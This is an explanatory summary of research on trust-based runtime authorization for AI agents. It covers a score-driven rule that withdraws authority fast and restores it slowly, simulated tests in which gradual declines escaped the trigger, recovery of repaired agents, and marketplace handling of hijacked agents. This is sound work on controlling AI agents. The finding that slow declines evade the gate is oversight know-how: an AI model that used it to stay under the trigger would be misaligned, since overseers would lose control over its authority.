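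*Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI* (Shihab, Felde and colleagues, 2026) tested a rule that withdraws authority at once and restores it in steps. The rule combines trust, stability and risk into a readiness score, which it uses to give the agent one of six levels of authority. If the score drops by more than 0.10 in one interval, the agent immediately falls to the level its new score supports. To rise one level, it needs three consecutive scores at least 0.05 above the boundary for that level.

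On 100 simulated records with a sudden decline, the rule cut authority in the same interval as the decline, two intervals sooner than a rule that required three readings before either cutting or restoring authority. It also began restoring authority sooner, 10.7 intervals after recovery started instead of 17.1. This may be partly because it had moved some agents to a lower level, from which the next boundary was easier to reach.

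When the same decline took between five and 20 intervals, the rule triggered in only four of the fastest declines, because no single drop in the others was large enough. Authority stayed above what readiness supported for about 16 to 19 of the 20 intervals, compared with about ten under the other rule. Shihab and colleagues suggest adding a second trigger that responds to a low score however slowly it fell, but they did not test one. Their records were synthetic and involved no agents.

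In *Trust-Gated Capability Control*, an agent's recovery time depends on how long it was failing. If its epistemic score has settled at a low of about 0.13 before somebody repairs it, the score takes about 110 steps at the original reliability of 0.9 to return to 0.55. An agent repaired after two or three failures would recover much sooner. A recovering agent needs work it can still do, because an agent that has lost every permission cannot show that it has improved. Low-risk tasks with frequent checks would provide that evidence.

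Agents may also judge a repaired partner by how its failures were spaced. In Chen's game, Claude Sonnet 4.6 directed 57 per cent of its checks at a teammate that had failed in the first two games, but 24 per cent at one that had failed in games one and five. An honest agent whose failures all occur during one short outage could therefore stay under suspicion longer than one that fails just as often at scattered times.

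An honest owner who regains control of a hijacked agent has a reasonable claim to its old reputation, because the owner who earned it is in charge again. But a dishonest owner could also blame an attacker for their own cheating. Before restoring the reputation, a marketplace could require the owner to replace the agent's keys, show how the attacker got in and pass inspections on a series of small jobs. It could also keep the failures on file, so that an owner who reported repeated takeovers would find each claim harder to make.
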